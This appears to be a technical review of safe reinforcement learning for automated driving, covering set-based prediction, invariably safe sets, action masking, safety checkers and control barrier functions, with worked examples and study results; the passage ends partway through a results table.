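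Wang and Althoff compared lane-based and set-based prediction on an example highway scene in which a nearby car changes lanes. Both methods were adequate for a prediction 0.4 seconds ahead. At 1 second, the car was outside the area predicted by the lane-based method but inside the set-based one. Their acceleration limit of 11.5 metres per second squared explains the difference. Under that limit, a car can move less than a metre sideways in 0.4 seconds but almost 6 metres, more than the width of a lane, in 1 second.

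A planner can use more than one kind of prediction. *SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a language model proposes manoeuvres, uses most likely trajectories to represent how drivers interact and set-based prediction to ensure safety. The predicted sets grow with time and can soon fill the road. Assuming that drivers obey traffic rules keeps the sets smaller. Pek and Althoff, for example, assume that a driver does not accelerate while being overtaken, which shortens the area that the car could occupy.

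### A collision-free plan can still end in a crash

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 36 metres per second and a stationary lorry is 100 metres ahead. A plan to hold this speed for two seconds covers 72 metres and hits nothing, so a program that checks only those two seconds will approve it. The car needs 92 metres to stop, so it could still have stopped in time when the program approved the plan, but by the end of the plan the lorry is only 28 metres away.

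The remedy is to require every plan to end in an invariably safe set, the set of states from which a collision-free continuation exists for all future time. Pek and Althoff illustrate this with a car that overtakes another at town speeds and merges behind a third, which is travelling at 11.1 metres per second. Two 3.5-second plans are collision-free. One ends at 10.3 metres per second, and the other ends 2.7 metres further on at 11.1. The slower plan ends in an invariably safe state because, if the third car brakes hard during the manoeuvre, the merging car has a gap of about 11.3 metres and needs 9.7 to stop. The faster plan does not, because the merging car would have 8.6 metres and need 11.0.

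Pek and Althoff find such states by working through the induction proof in reverse. They start with a state that is easy to judge, in which the vehicle is standing still behind a stopped car. They then add every state from which the vehicle can reach that one within a short time without a collision, then every state from which it can reach those, and so on.

Computing the whole set this way would take too long in a moving car, so the method uses two parts of it with simple formulas. One part contains the states with a safe distance to the car ahead, and the other contains the states with enough room to swerve into the next lane and keep a safe distance there. In the overtaking example, computing these parts and checking the end of a plan took less than 0.3 milliseconds once the prediction was available. The edge of the computed set was never more than 3.1 metres from an outer estimate of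 the true set, so the simplification left out very little of the true set.

A lane change can endanger the car behind in the new lane, so Wang and Althoff also require a safe distance to that car. With the same brakes and reaction time as before, a car that moves over at 25 metres per second in front of one travelling at 36 must leave a gap of about 53 metres.

On highways, *SanDRA* lets a plan end with the car under an adaptive cruise controller instead of at a standstill. Engineers have proved the controller correct, and it can follow the vehicle ahead indefinitely. *DualShield* (2026) finds the unsafe states by treating each encounter as a game in which the ego vehicle tries to maximize the smallest distance between the two cars and the other car tries to minimize it. A state is unsafe if the ego vehicle cannot prevent a collision even with its best moves. The game accounts for each car's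 responses to the other, which many forward predictions leave out.

### What each guarantee costs

The more an engineer can specify about the car and the traffic, the stronger the guarantee. Wang and Althoff's review lists 29 studies of safe reinforcement learning for driving and gives the type of guarantee for each. The table below orders 27 of them from weakest guarantee to strongest.

| Guarantee | What the engineer supplies | What still has to be true | Studies |
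|---|---|---|---|
| None | A reward, or a plausible safety rule | Nothing, since the method promises nothing | 14 |
| Probabilistic | Probabilities for how traffic moves | Real traffic follows those probabilities | 3 |
| One time step | A model of the car and limits on what others can do before the next decision | A safe action will exist at the next decision too | 2 |
| Planning horizon | The same for several seconds | No unavoidable crash lies just beyond the horizon | 4 |
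| Unlimited time, under legal safety | Traffic rules and an invariably safe state to end in | Others obey the rules, and the models are right | 4 |

The guarantees in the other two studies depend on the vehicle model. One holds if the model is accurate, and the other holds for a simplified, linear version of the car's motion.

Eight of the 14 studies without a safety guarantee used a mask or a checker. Some relied on a prediction that could be wrong, some kept the same gap at every speed, and one assumed that braking is always safe at an intersection, although a car that brakes in the middle of one may stop in the path of crossing traffic. A mask or checker built on a faulty test may still prevent many crashes, but it does not guarantee safety.

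Probabilistic guarantees suit engineers who have data but no firm limits on disturbances. Krasowski notes that a program can learn the model it needs from samples, and that no stronger guarantee is possible if a disturbance has no upper limit. The planner in *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) limits the probability of a collision, but its predictions can still differ from what other cars do. Earlier work with the same kind of limit dealt with this by replanning very often, so that the car carries out only the first and least uncertain part of each plan.

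The four guarantees for a planning horizon are weaker than they look in the table. Two of the studies considered only stationary obstacles, and in a third a single policy controlled every vehicle. Only the fourth required the ego vehicle to deal with independent drivers.

Researchers disagree about whether a guarantee for unlimited time is practical. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls reasoning over an infinite horizon infeasible in practice and recommends a sufficiently long finite one. In its experiments, a much longer horizon eliminated all the remaining collisions. That is good evidence for those test conditions, but the right length depends on speed. A horizon that leaves time to stop at 13 metres per second may be far too short at 36. Pek and Althoff agree that finding the complete set of safe states takes too much computation, but they argue that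 a car needs only part of it.

All four studies with an unlimited guarantee used action masking with a fixed list of actions, on highways or at intersections. According to Wang and Althoff, nobody had yet combined such a guarantee with continuous steering and acceleration, which their own safety checker is meant to do. Althoff also co-wrote three of the four studies, so the strongest results come from a fairly small group of researchers.

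### When other drivers break the rules

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines legal safety as never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who introduced RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that a much stricter standard is unworkable because nobody could drive if they had to allow for everyone else's most extreme behaviour.

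An action can be legally safe and still get passengers hurt, because legal safety only determines who is to blame for a collision. When Wang and Althoff tested their checker with random actions, 11.5 per cent of the runs ended in a collision that they attributed to other vehicles. However, those vehicles were replaying recorded journeys and could not react to the ego vehicle.

Pek and Althoff consider an illegal cut-in. The speeds are the same as in the earlier example, 20 and 13.5 metres per second. The slower car moves over with only about 12 metres between the bumpers, when the safe distance is 19.6 metres. The ego vehicle is then no longer guaranteed to stop in time if the other car brakes hard. It can still swerve into the lane the other car just left, provided it starts within 0.15 seconds. If something blocks that lane, the only way out is the hard shoulder. Wang and Althoff left swerving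 out of their safe set because it took extra computing time and added little room in their highway scenes.

When Wang and Althoff's program detects that a car has broken a rule, it raises the limits it assumes for that car or stops assuming that the car will keep a safe distance. The predicted area then grows and the safe set shrinks, sometimes until it is empty. In that case, the ego vehicle continues with its last verified plan. If that plan runs out before the program finds a new one, an emergency planner fully brakes or accelerates, without any guarantee of safety.

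A planner can also reduce risk before a manoeuvre begins. *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* divides a manoeuvre such as overtaking into safe sections and a critical stretch between a "point of no return" and a "point of guaranteed arrival". A crash may follow if another driver breaks the planner's assumptions during the critical stretch, so the planner makes this stretch as short as it can.

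### When the sensors or the vehicle model are wrong

The calculation can easily include small measurement errors. Wang and Althoff allow for an error of 0.1 metres in the ego vehicle's position and 0.1 metres per second in its speed by starting the calculation from a small region instead of a point. Pek and Althoff handle limited vision by placing imaginary stationary obstacles at the edge of the sensors' view, so the car never drives too fast to stop within the distance it can see. At 36 metres per second, it must see at least 92 metres ahead. But if the sensors miss a pedestrian 40 metres away, the pedestrian appears in no predicted set, and the program may approve a plan that hits them. Pek and Althoff also do not consider software errors, and they assume that backup hardware handles faults.

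An error in the vehicle model can be just as serious. Wang and Althoff's parameters allow the ego vehicle to brake at up to 11.5 metres per second squared, which is more than most passenger cars can manage even on a dry road. At 36 metres per second, this rate gives a safe distance of 67 metres to a stationary obstacle. A car that can brake at only 8 metres per second squared would still be travelling at about 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when it reached the obstacle, even though the safety proof was correct for the modelled car.

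Conformance checking is meant to catch such errors. Engineers record how the real vehicle behaves and widen the model until its predictions contain every measurement. The basic requirement is reachset conformance, which means that at each moment the model allows every outcome the real system can produce. If the model then never reaches a collision, neither does the real system. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) explains that rules about a whole sequence of events need a stricter version, in which the model can reproduce each recorded run from start to finish.

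No number of recordings can prove conformance in general, as *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) acknowledges, because engineers can check only the runs they have. They can, however, estimate how likely the next run is to fit. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a lower limit for this probability, averaged over possible sets of test runs:

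1 − (number of fitted parameters) / (number of test runs + 1)

They tried the method on a car brake on a test bench. In eight runs, the brake slowed the equivalent of a car from 100 km/h, with the disc cold, hot, wet or corroded. A conventional model fitted to six of the runs predicted the pressure poorly, with squared errors about 8 to 16 times those of models fitted to each run separately. Another model predicted a range of outcomes, and that range contained all six runs and the two not used to fit it.

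The statistical support for that model is still weak. With six parameters and six runs, the formula guarantees a probability of only 14 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent would take 599 runs, and 99.9 per cent 5,999. Lützow and colleagues say that a useful guarantee needs many more tests under more varied conditions. So even a hard guarantee for unlimited time relies on a vehicle model that engineers can support only probabilistically.

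The estimate also assumes that future braking resembles the tests. When Lützow and colleagues doubled a setting in the brake's pressure controller, the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed. A software update can therefore invalidate a safety proof even if the policy and the shield are unchanged. In this case, one new recording was enough to widen the model to cover the new behaviour. Before such recordings exist, engineers can only add a safety margin by judgement, with no statistical guarantee.

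## How does action masking confine a policy to safe manoeuvres?

Behind an action mask, a policy still learns by trial and error, but only with actions that a program has already verified.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the ego vehicle is in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway and closing on a lorry, with another car alongside on the left. Each decision then takes five steps:

1. The sensors supply the state, which includes the positions and speeds of the vehicles nearby.
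2. A program works out how the car would move under each of the five actions and applies the safety function φ.
3. The program writes down the mask, a list with a 1 for every action that passed and a 0 for every other.
4. The policy chooses among the actions marked 1.
5. The car's controllers carry out the chosen action until the next decision.

A policy trained by PPO gives each action a probability. The mask sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1. Krasowski and colleagues write this as

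π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) · π(a|s) / Σ π(a′|s)

where π is the original policy, π_m is the masked one, and the sum runs over the verified actions a′. The table applies the formula to the motorway example, with invented numbers.

| Action | Original probability | Passes the test? | Masked probability | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 0.30 | No | 0 | 7 |
| Idle | 0.20 | Yes | 0.50 | 5 |
| Slower | 0.10 | Yes | 0.25 | 4 |
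| Lane left | 0.30 | No | 0 | 9 |
| Lane right | 0.10 | Yes | 0.25 | 3 |

The three verified actions had a combined probability of 0.4, so the formula divides each of their probabilities by 0.4. "Idle" remains twice as likely as "slower". A DQN has Q-values instead of probabilities. It would normally take "lane left", but with the mask it takes "idle", the verified action with the highest Q-value. When it explores, it also draws its random action from the verified ones.

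The formula works with any rule for removing actions, including rules that have little to do with collisions. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) tests a mask in CARLA that removes abrupt steering changes. This makes driving smoother, but the mask does not check for other cars.

### Why the learning target needs the mask too

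A DQN's learning target includes the value of the best next action. With a mask, the target should consider only the actions that the car will be allowed to take:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over verified actions a′ only

To see what happens otherwise, go back one decision in the motorway example. The car can choose "faster", which earns 1 point and leads to the situation in the table. Or it can choose "slower", which earns 0.5 points and lets the car on the left go past, so that the left lane is free. The best action after that is worth 7 and passes the test. With γ at 0.9, the targets are:

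| First action | Target that ignores the mask | Target that respects it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 | 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 |
| Slower | 0.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8 |

If the target ignores the mask, the car speeds up to make a lane change that the mask then forbids, and it gets stuck behind the lorry, which is safe but slow. More training does not help, because the car never carries out "lane left" in that situation and so never gathers the experience that would lower that action's value of 9.

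*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) used a small decision tree to prove that a learner can miss the best safe policy if it applies the mask only when selecting actions and not in the Q-learning target. The path with the highest return, 3, ran through an unsafe state. The learner that applied the mask only when selecting actions headed for that path, was blocked and ended with a return of 1. A learner that also applied the mask in the target found a safe path with a return of 2. In larger trees with ten tempting but unsafe branches, the learner with the masked target needed up to 90 per cent fewer samples than one that received an infinite penalty for entering an unsafe state.

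PPO avoids this error because it learns from the returns of actions the car took. But its updates also depend on how probable each action was, so they should use the masked probabilities. These are easy to compute for five actions but much harder for continuous steering.

### Masks at junctions without traffic lights

Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, used a mask to teach a car to turn at a junction without lights or signs. From a standstill, the car can wait or accelerate at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second squared. For each acceleration, a program predicts the positions of all the cars until the turn is complete. It assumes that the other cars hold their speed, but surrounds each car with a margin that starts at 2 metres and grows with time, based on past prediction errors. If the turning car's predicted region overlaps another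 car's, the program masks that acceleration.

The researchers trained each DQN on 20,000 turns in SUMO, a traffic simulator, with a speed limit of 13.4 metres per second. One network learned to avoid making other cars brake, and another learned to keep as far from them as possible. The researchers recorded no collisions during training, although neither reward penalised collisions.

The mask limited which turns the car could make, and the network learned which to take. After about 7,000 turns, the network trained for distance had largely stopped using openings that brought it within 10 metres of another car, though it ran out of time more often. It often let a car pass in light traffic even when the mask allowed it to go, but tended to take the first opening in heavy traffic. Isele and colleagues then tried this network on a real car turning left at a T-junction in Mountain View, California,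 but published no figures from those drives.

The mathematical guarantee given by Isele and colleagues is much weaker than the training record. It rests on Chebyshev's inequality, which says that the probability that a value lies k or more standard deviations from its mean is at most 1/k². The inequality holds for every distribution with a finite variance. Isele and colleagues halve this limit because only errors in one direction are dangerous, such as a car arriving earlier than predicted.

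In their worked example, the safety margin is 15 metres. Random noise in the other car's position has a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the driver's deliberate control has one of 4 metres. They assume that the driver wants to avoid a crash and moves 8 metres away from the danger. The noise would then have to cover 15 + 8 = 23 metres, or 7.67 of its standard deviations, to use up the margin. The limit is therefore

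1 / (2 × 7.67²) ≈ 0.0085

or about 0.85 per cent per vehicle. With five other vehicles, it is about 4 per cent per turn.

If cars left their margins in 0.85 per cent of cases, the upper limit, 20,000 turns with one other car each would produce about 170 such cases. The absence of collisions is consistent with this limit because Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution, so it usually overstates the risk, and a car that leaves its margin does not necessarily hit anything. The simulated drivers also brake for the ego vehicle. But the results show only that the mask works with drivers like those in the simulator, and a limit of 0.85 per cent would be far too high for a real road.

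Halving the limit is also valid only if the distribution is symmetric about its mean. Errors in predicting drivers probably aren't symmetric, since a car can brake much harder than it can accelerate. Without symmetry, Cantelli's inequality, the standard one-sided result, gives a limit of 1/(1 + k²), or about 1.7 per cent. The assumption about the driver's intentions matters even more. If the driver speeds up to close the gap and moves 8 metres towards the danger, the noise has to cover only 7 metres, and the limit rises to about 16 per cent.

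Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, calculated the risks before training. They used a probabilistic model checker, a program that works out how likely an outcome is from a model of how the situation can change. Their basic scene is a T-junction with the ego vehicle, one other car and one pedestrian. They divided positions into steps of 2 metres and speeds into steps of 2 metres per second, which gave about 23 million states. For each state s and each of four accelerations a, the program finds the probability P of reaching the goal without a collision:

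P(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · max P(s′, a′)

Here T is the probability that the situation changes from s to s′, the sum runs over every s′, and the maximum runs over the next accelerations a′. P is 1 at the goal and 0 after a collision. The program repeats the calculation until the values settle. The mask then keeps every acceleration for which P is above a threshold that the engineer chooses. Because of the maximum, P is calculated as if the car will act as safely as it can from the next step on. But the policy may pick any acceleration the mask keeps, so the true risk can be higher.

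For busier junctions, the program pairs each car with each pedestrian, looks up P for every pair and uses the lowest value. At ten decisions per second, this became too slow to run in real time with more than seven cars and one pedestrian.

The policies with this mask had no collisions in 10,000 simulations, even in scenarios where the sensors missed one road user in ten or buildings blocked the view. In the busiest scenario, the masked policy crossed about as fast as an unmasked one, which had collisions, and about twice as fast as a set of hand-written rules. But the simulated cars and pedestrians followed the same model of behaviour that the model checker used. The test therefore shows that the mask works with poor sensors, but not how well it works when people behave differently from the model.

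### Masks tested on recorded traffic

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff used about five hours of real traffic recordings from German motorways in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (2020). They created each task by removing one car from a recording. The policy had to drive from that car's starting point to the place it had reached about 12 seconds later, by changing lanes or staying in lane. Their program tested each option with set-based prediction and checked that the car could brake safely at the end of the plan. If every option failed, an adaptive cruise controller with its own safety proof took over.

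*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) extended the method to towns. Each of the policy's 63 actions combines one of three lane choices, one of three directions at the next junction and one of seven accelerations. Every plan must keep the ego vehicle in an invariably safe set, where it has enough room to brake for the vehicle ahead. At a junction, the program also predicts when other cars could reach the ego vehicle's path, and rejects an action if the ego vehicle might still be there at that time. The researchers trained and tested the policy on about 5,000 scenarios from three junctions in Aachen.

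The table shows the results of both studies on scenarios held back from training. It excludes collisions the researchers attributed to other vehicles, such as a recorded car rear-ending the ego vehicle.

| Test | Collisions, no mask | Collisions, mask | Goals reached, no mask | Goals reached, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, network with memory | 1.3% | 0% | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| Motorway, network without memory | 0.8% | 0% | 97.1% | 75.4% |
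| Aachen, Bendplatz | 4.1% | 0% | 65.9% | 29.9% |
| Aachen, Frankenburg | 7.2% | 0% | 44.4% | 25.3% |
| Aachen, Heckstraße | 1.4% | 0% | 75.0% | 28.8% |

The masks prevented every collision that the ego vehicle would have caused, but in town the masked car failed to reach its goal more than two-thirds of the time. The researchers attribute this mainly to the cautious parameter settings that the guarantee requires. They suggest that adding urban traffic rules to the test could make the car less cautious at crowded junctions. When they removed the junction test and kept only the lane test, the policy reached more goals than the unmasked policy at two of the three junctions. However, it also caused collisions in 1.9 to 4.6 per cent of scenarios, and only the two tests together reduced that figure to zero.

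The urban scenarios were also easier than real driving. The researchers left out pedestrians and cyclists, gave the car the exact position of every vehicle and dropped scenarios that began in a state they could not verify as safe. They excluded a fourth junction because the masked car mostly stopped there, as the program did not account for traffic signs and lights.

The motorway study also tested the policies with the mask switched off after training. Policies trained with a mask then crashed in 23 per cent of scenarios if they had memory and 27 per cent if they did not, compared with about 1 per cent for policies trained without a mask. The mask had kept them out of dangerous situations, so they had never learned to handle such situations. A policy trained with a mask therefore still needs it after training.

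Adding a mask after training worked much better. Policies trained without one caused no collisions once the researchers switched it on, and they reached 87 per cent of their goals, as many as the best policy trained with the mask. Training with the mask took about 16 times as long. It needed 1 million steps instead of 3 million, but each step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112 because the program had to plan and test a trajectory for every action. A policy that learns on a real car needs the mask from the start, but if it learns in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, an engineer can save that time by adding the mask after training, before the car goes on the road.

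### What the engineer has to supply

A mask needs a list of actions, a model that predicts how other road users will move, and a fallback. The prediction model requires the most expert knowledge and largely determines what the mask can guarantee. Isele and colleagues needed only measurements of past prediction errors, whereas Bouton and colleagues had to specify a probability for every change in the scene. In two studies, Krasowski and colleagues needed firm limits on how other cars can move, which allowed a hard guarantee.

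The car uses the fallback when the mask leaves no action, which makes the denominator in the masked policy's formula zero. In theory this cannot happen after a verified action, because φ accepts an action only if another verified action will follow. In practice it can happen if another driver breaks the rules, if φ looks only a few seconds ahead or accepts some risk, or if the list of actions lacks the one manoeuvre that would be safe.

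In the study by Isele and colleagues, the car's fallback is to keep waiting, because it has not yet entered the junction. The car of Bouton and colleagues takes the acceleration with the highest probability of success, even if that probability is low. In the urban study, the program attaches an emergency manoeuvre to every action and verifies the two together. In this manoeuvre, the car brakes to a standstill or, if it is already crossing, accelerates out of the junction and then brakes. If the next mask is empty, the car carries out the manoeuvre attached to its last action, so the guarantee still holds as long as other drivers obey the rules. The policy loses 10 points each time, which teaches it to avoid such situations.

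The list of actions has to be short because the program tests every action at each decision. Five manoeuvres need five tests, but a grid of 21 steering angles and 21 accelerations would need 441. A safety checker would test only the action the policy chose. Yet a list that is too short can leave the car without a good way to avoid danger. The strongest braking on Bouton and colleagues' list is 4 metres per second squared, about half of what most cars can manage on a dry road. Krasowski and colleagues point out that if the test verifies only one or two actions, the policy has too few alternatives to learn which is best.

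### Masks for continuous steering and acceleration

A program cannot test continuous control values one at a time, so it has to calculate the whole set of safe values at once. For acceleration in a single lane, this set is an interval. *SECRM-2D* (Shi, Smirnov and colleagues, 2024) solves the safe-distance formula for the ego vehicle's speed, which gives the highest acceleration that still lets it stop in time if the car ahead brakes fully. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second behind a car doing 25. Both can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the reaction time is 0.1 seconds, and the cars must stop at least 2 metres apart. With a gap of 23 metres, the ego vehicle may accelerate at up to 2.1 metres per second squared. With a gap of 22 metres, it must slow down slightly. Lane changes remain discrete, and the method forbids them when the gap in front or behind would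 be too small. In simulation, the car avoided crashes during training and testing.

The policy's output also has to stay inside the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues proposed the first continuous mask, which rescales the full range of actions to fit the safe interval. If the policy can steer up to 45 degrees either way but only angles up to 9 degrees are safe, the mask divides every angle by five, so 30 degrees becomes 6. Their mask requires both ranges to have the same centre. If the safe angles run from −5 to 25 degrees, it can use only those from −5 to 5.

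A tyre that is braking hard has less grip left for turning, so the safe combinations of steering and braking form a more complicated shape than a rectangle. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) develops three masks for such shapes. The ray mask moves the chosen action in a straight line toward the centre of the safe set, scaling its distance from the centre so that actions on the edge of the full range land on the edge of the safe set. The generator mask has the policy choose in a simpler space, and a linear formula converts each choice into a safe action. The distributional mask is the continuous version of the five-action formula and gives every action outside the safe set a probability of zero.

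None of the four control tasks used to test the masks involved driving. In one, an agent had to steer round an obstacle to a goal. The average return was −71 without a mask, −60 when a program replaced unsafe actions at random, and between −20 and 19 with the three masks. The distributional mask was much slower than the other two. On a walking robot with six controls, it took about 170 times as much computing time as unmasked training, compared with 1.6 times for the generator mask and 2.7 times for the ray mask.

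The distributional mask also had a flaw in how it learned. The logarithm of a masked probability is

log π_m(a|s) = log π(a|s) − log Z(s)

where Z is the total probability that the original policy gives to the safe set. Suppose the policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, but only values up to 1 are safe. Z is then 0.16, and every safe acceleration becomes about six times as likely as before. Z changes whenever training changes the policy, but the 2024 method treated it as constant, so an update could push the policy in the wrong direction.

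*Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) calculates or approximates Z instead. In two tasks with several obstacles, policies without this correction failed to learn, while the best corrected ones earned high returns. Results were more mixed for balancing a drone, where one uncorrected version did slightly better than the approximations.

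Some recent continuous masks are simpler but give up the guarantee. The driving system in *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) clips planned paths to avoid the stationary obstacles it currently detects, and leaves the policy to learn about moving ones. *CAMEL* (2025), a general method, uses limits suggested by a language model, but applies them only part of the time because they may be poor.

The methods that Stolz and his co-authors tested need a safe set without gaps, but driving often produces gaps. If an obstacle blocks the middle of the road, the car can steer round it to the left or the right, but every angle in between leads to a crash. The 2025 paper derives a mask for such cases that first picks one of the safe regions, with probability proportional to what the original policy gives it, and then picks an action within that region. Its experiments did not test learning with separate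 regions, so nobody knows yet how well a policy would learn to choose a side.

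## How does a safety checker correct an action the policy has already chosen?

A safety checker runs after the policy has chosen an action, so it only has to test that action and, if the action fails, find one safe alternative. A mask for continuous steering and acceleration has to describe every safe combination before the policy chooses. *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) uses a checker instead of a mask because computing the whole region of safe actions and building it into the policy can be intractable. With a checker, the policy can remain an ordinary neural network that draws its steering and acceleration from the full range.

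### Replacement and projection

Replacement and projection both leave an action unchanged if it passes the safety test φ. If it fails, replacement executes ψ(s), a verified action that may not resemble the one the policy chose. This action is either a manoeuvre prepared by a failsafe controller or a random draw from the set of verified actions. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a random draw requires the whole set to be known, so only the failsafe controller is practical when a scene is complex and time is short.

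Projection instead executes the action â that solves

minimise dist(a, â) subject to φ(s, â) = 1

where dist measures how far apart two actions are. Suppose the policy wants to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, but the only safe options are to brake at between 1 and 8. The failsafe controller might brake at 8, a random draw brakes at 4.5 on average, and projection brakes at 1.

Projection changes the current action as little as possible, but *FAITH* (2026) points out that the smallest change is not necessarily the best one for the task. For example, a car trying to merge ahead of another might accelerate slightly more than is safe. The nearest safe acceleration may leave it level with the other car, unable to merge ahead or behind. Firm braking would have let it merge behind, but that is a larger change. Projection also gives no answer when no action is safe, because it does not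 rank unsafe actions by how much harm they would do.

### Checkers built from simple rules

In *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used replacement on a two-lane road in CARLA. Without protection, 14.5 per cent of training epochs (single drives) ended in a collision, as did 3.46 per cent of trials after the policy converged. Their results table gives a lower training figure of 8.6 per cent (129 collisions in 1,500 epochs), and they do not explain the difference. They attribute the collisions mainly to the car's inability to estimate other drivers' intentions.

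Chen and colleagues' checker, which they call a supervisor, predicts whether a driver stuck behind a slow car will pull out in front of the ego vehicle. It uses regret theory, which describes how people choose between risky options by comparing what they could lose with each and anticipating their regret. The modelled driver weighs the time lost behind the slow car against the risk of a collision. The estimated chance of a safe lane change is the time until the approaching car arrives, divided by 3.5 seconds, with a maximum of 1. If that car is 10 metres behind and 5 metres per second faster, it arrives in 2 seconds and the chance is 57 per cent. The model then adjusts this number, because people perceive probabilities as higher or lower than they are. With the settings for the one driver Chen and colleagues tested, 57 per cent is treated as only about 8 per cent, so the modelled driver is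 very cautious.

The supervisor projects the motion of the cars 0.7 seconds ahead. If the policy's action would bring the ego vehicle too close to another car, the supervisor uses fixed rules to replace it, so the ego vehicle stays in its lane instead of changing lanes, or slows down instead of speeding up. With the supervisor, the ego vehicle had no collisions during training.

This is weaker evidence than it seems because the simulated drivers followed the same regret model that the supervisor used to predict them. The model matched only 83 per cent of the real driver's decisions, even on the data used to fit it. The look-ahead also covers only 1.3 metres of sideways movement at the car's sideways speed of 1.8 metres per second, well short of a full lane change.

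Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, combined a gap rule with a learned prediction on a simulated three-lane motorway. The rule requires

gap − T · closing speed > minimum gap

where T is a minimum time to collision. If an action breaks the rule, the checker replaces it with "maintain", "brake" or "hard brake", depending on how soon the cars would collide.

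The gap this rule requires grows in proportion to the closing speed, but a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. For example, with T at 2 seconds and a minimum gap of 10 metres, a car travelling at 36 metres per second satisfies the rule 83 metres behind a stationary lorry, even though it needs about 92 metres to stop.

The learned part is a neural network that predicts the next several states from recorded driving. If a predicted state breaks the gap rule, the policy receives a penalty, but the car still carries out the action. This prediction is therefore a form of reward shaping added to action replacement. In 3,000 test runs, the policy trained with both parts had significantly fewer collisions than the one trained with the gap rule alone. It still had some collisions, and had more of them in denser traffic. Baheri and colleagues acknowledge that even one collision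 is unacceptable in a self-driving car.

A checker can judge actions against an existing safe controller. Zoon (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a checker that permits only actions within a range around the one a safe initial policy would take. The width of the range depends on how safe the current situation is. A car with this checker had no collisions during or after training, and neither did a car whose checker tested the predicted next state instead. Both cars drove only on straight roads in the CARLA simulator.

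### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly a car may use up its safety margin. The engineer chooses a function h(s) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a car following another, h can be the spare gap, which is the actual gap minus the safe distance. The checker then requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − β) · h(current state)

where β is a fraction between 0 and 1. If β is 0.2, a spare gap of 10 metres may fall to 8 metres in one step and no further. The step after that may bring it down to 6.4 metres, and the next to 5.1. After ten steps at least 1.1 metres remain, and the spare gap never reaches zero. With a larger β, the car may close in faster and the checker intervenes later.

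The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this step-by-step version especially natural for reinforcement learning, because a policy also makes decisions at intervals. Wang uses the continuous version, in which h may fall no faster than k · h per second, with k normally set to 3. At intervals of 0.04 seconds, h can therefore fall by at most about 12 per cent per step.

A short calculation turns this condition into a limit on acceleration. Suppose both cars can brake at a rate b, and ignore the reaction time, as Wang does. If the ego vehicle travels at v and the car ahead at v_f, the spare gap is

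h = gap − v²/(2b) + v_f²/(2b)

The checker assumes that the car ahead is braking as hard as it can. If the ego vehicle accelerates at u, the three terms on the right change at these rates:

- The gap changes at v_f − v.
- The ego vehicle's braking distance grows at v · u/b, which reduces h.
- The braking distance of the car ahead shrinks at v_f, which also reduces h.

The two v_f terms cancel, so h falls at a rate of v(1 + u/b). This rate must not exceed k · h, which gives

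u ≤ b · (k · h/v − 1)

The table shows the resulting limits for a car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, with k set to 3.

| Spare gap | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 15 m | 4 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 |
| 5 m | −4 m/s² |
| 0 m | −8 m/s² |

If the policy chooses an acceleration of 2 with 10 metres to spare, projection changes it to 0 and the car holds its speed. With 15 metres to spare, the acceleration stays at 2. Even with no distance to spare, the checker commands no more than full braking, which the car can deliver.

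A real checker enforces many such conditions at once, including some on steering. If each one is linear in the controls, the safe combinations of controls form a region with straight edges. Finding the point in that region closest to the policy's action is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Choosing h is the difficult part, and Krasowski and colleagues note that finding a suitable function is not trivial, especially around moving obstacles.

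### A barrier function for motorway driving

Wang's policy sets the car's turning rate and acceleration directly. The barrier functions cover the distances to the cars ahead and behind, the lane and road edges, the speed limit and tyre grip. The car may leave its lane only if the gaps in the next lane exceed the safe distance.

Wang trained policies with PPO on scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The protected policy had no accidents in training, while the unprotected one still collided in about 5 per cent of runs after converging. The table gives the policies' results on recordings held back from training. One policy also received a penalty proportional to the size of each correction.

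| Training | Checker during test | Collisions | Left the road | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | Off | 3.07% | 0.70% | 83.36% |
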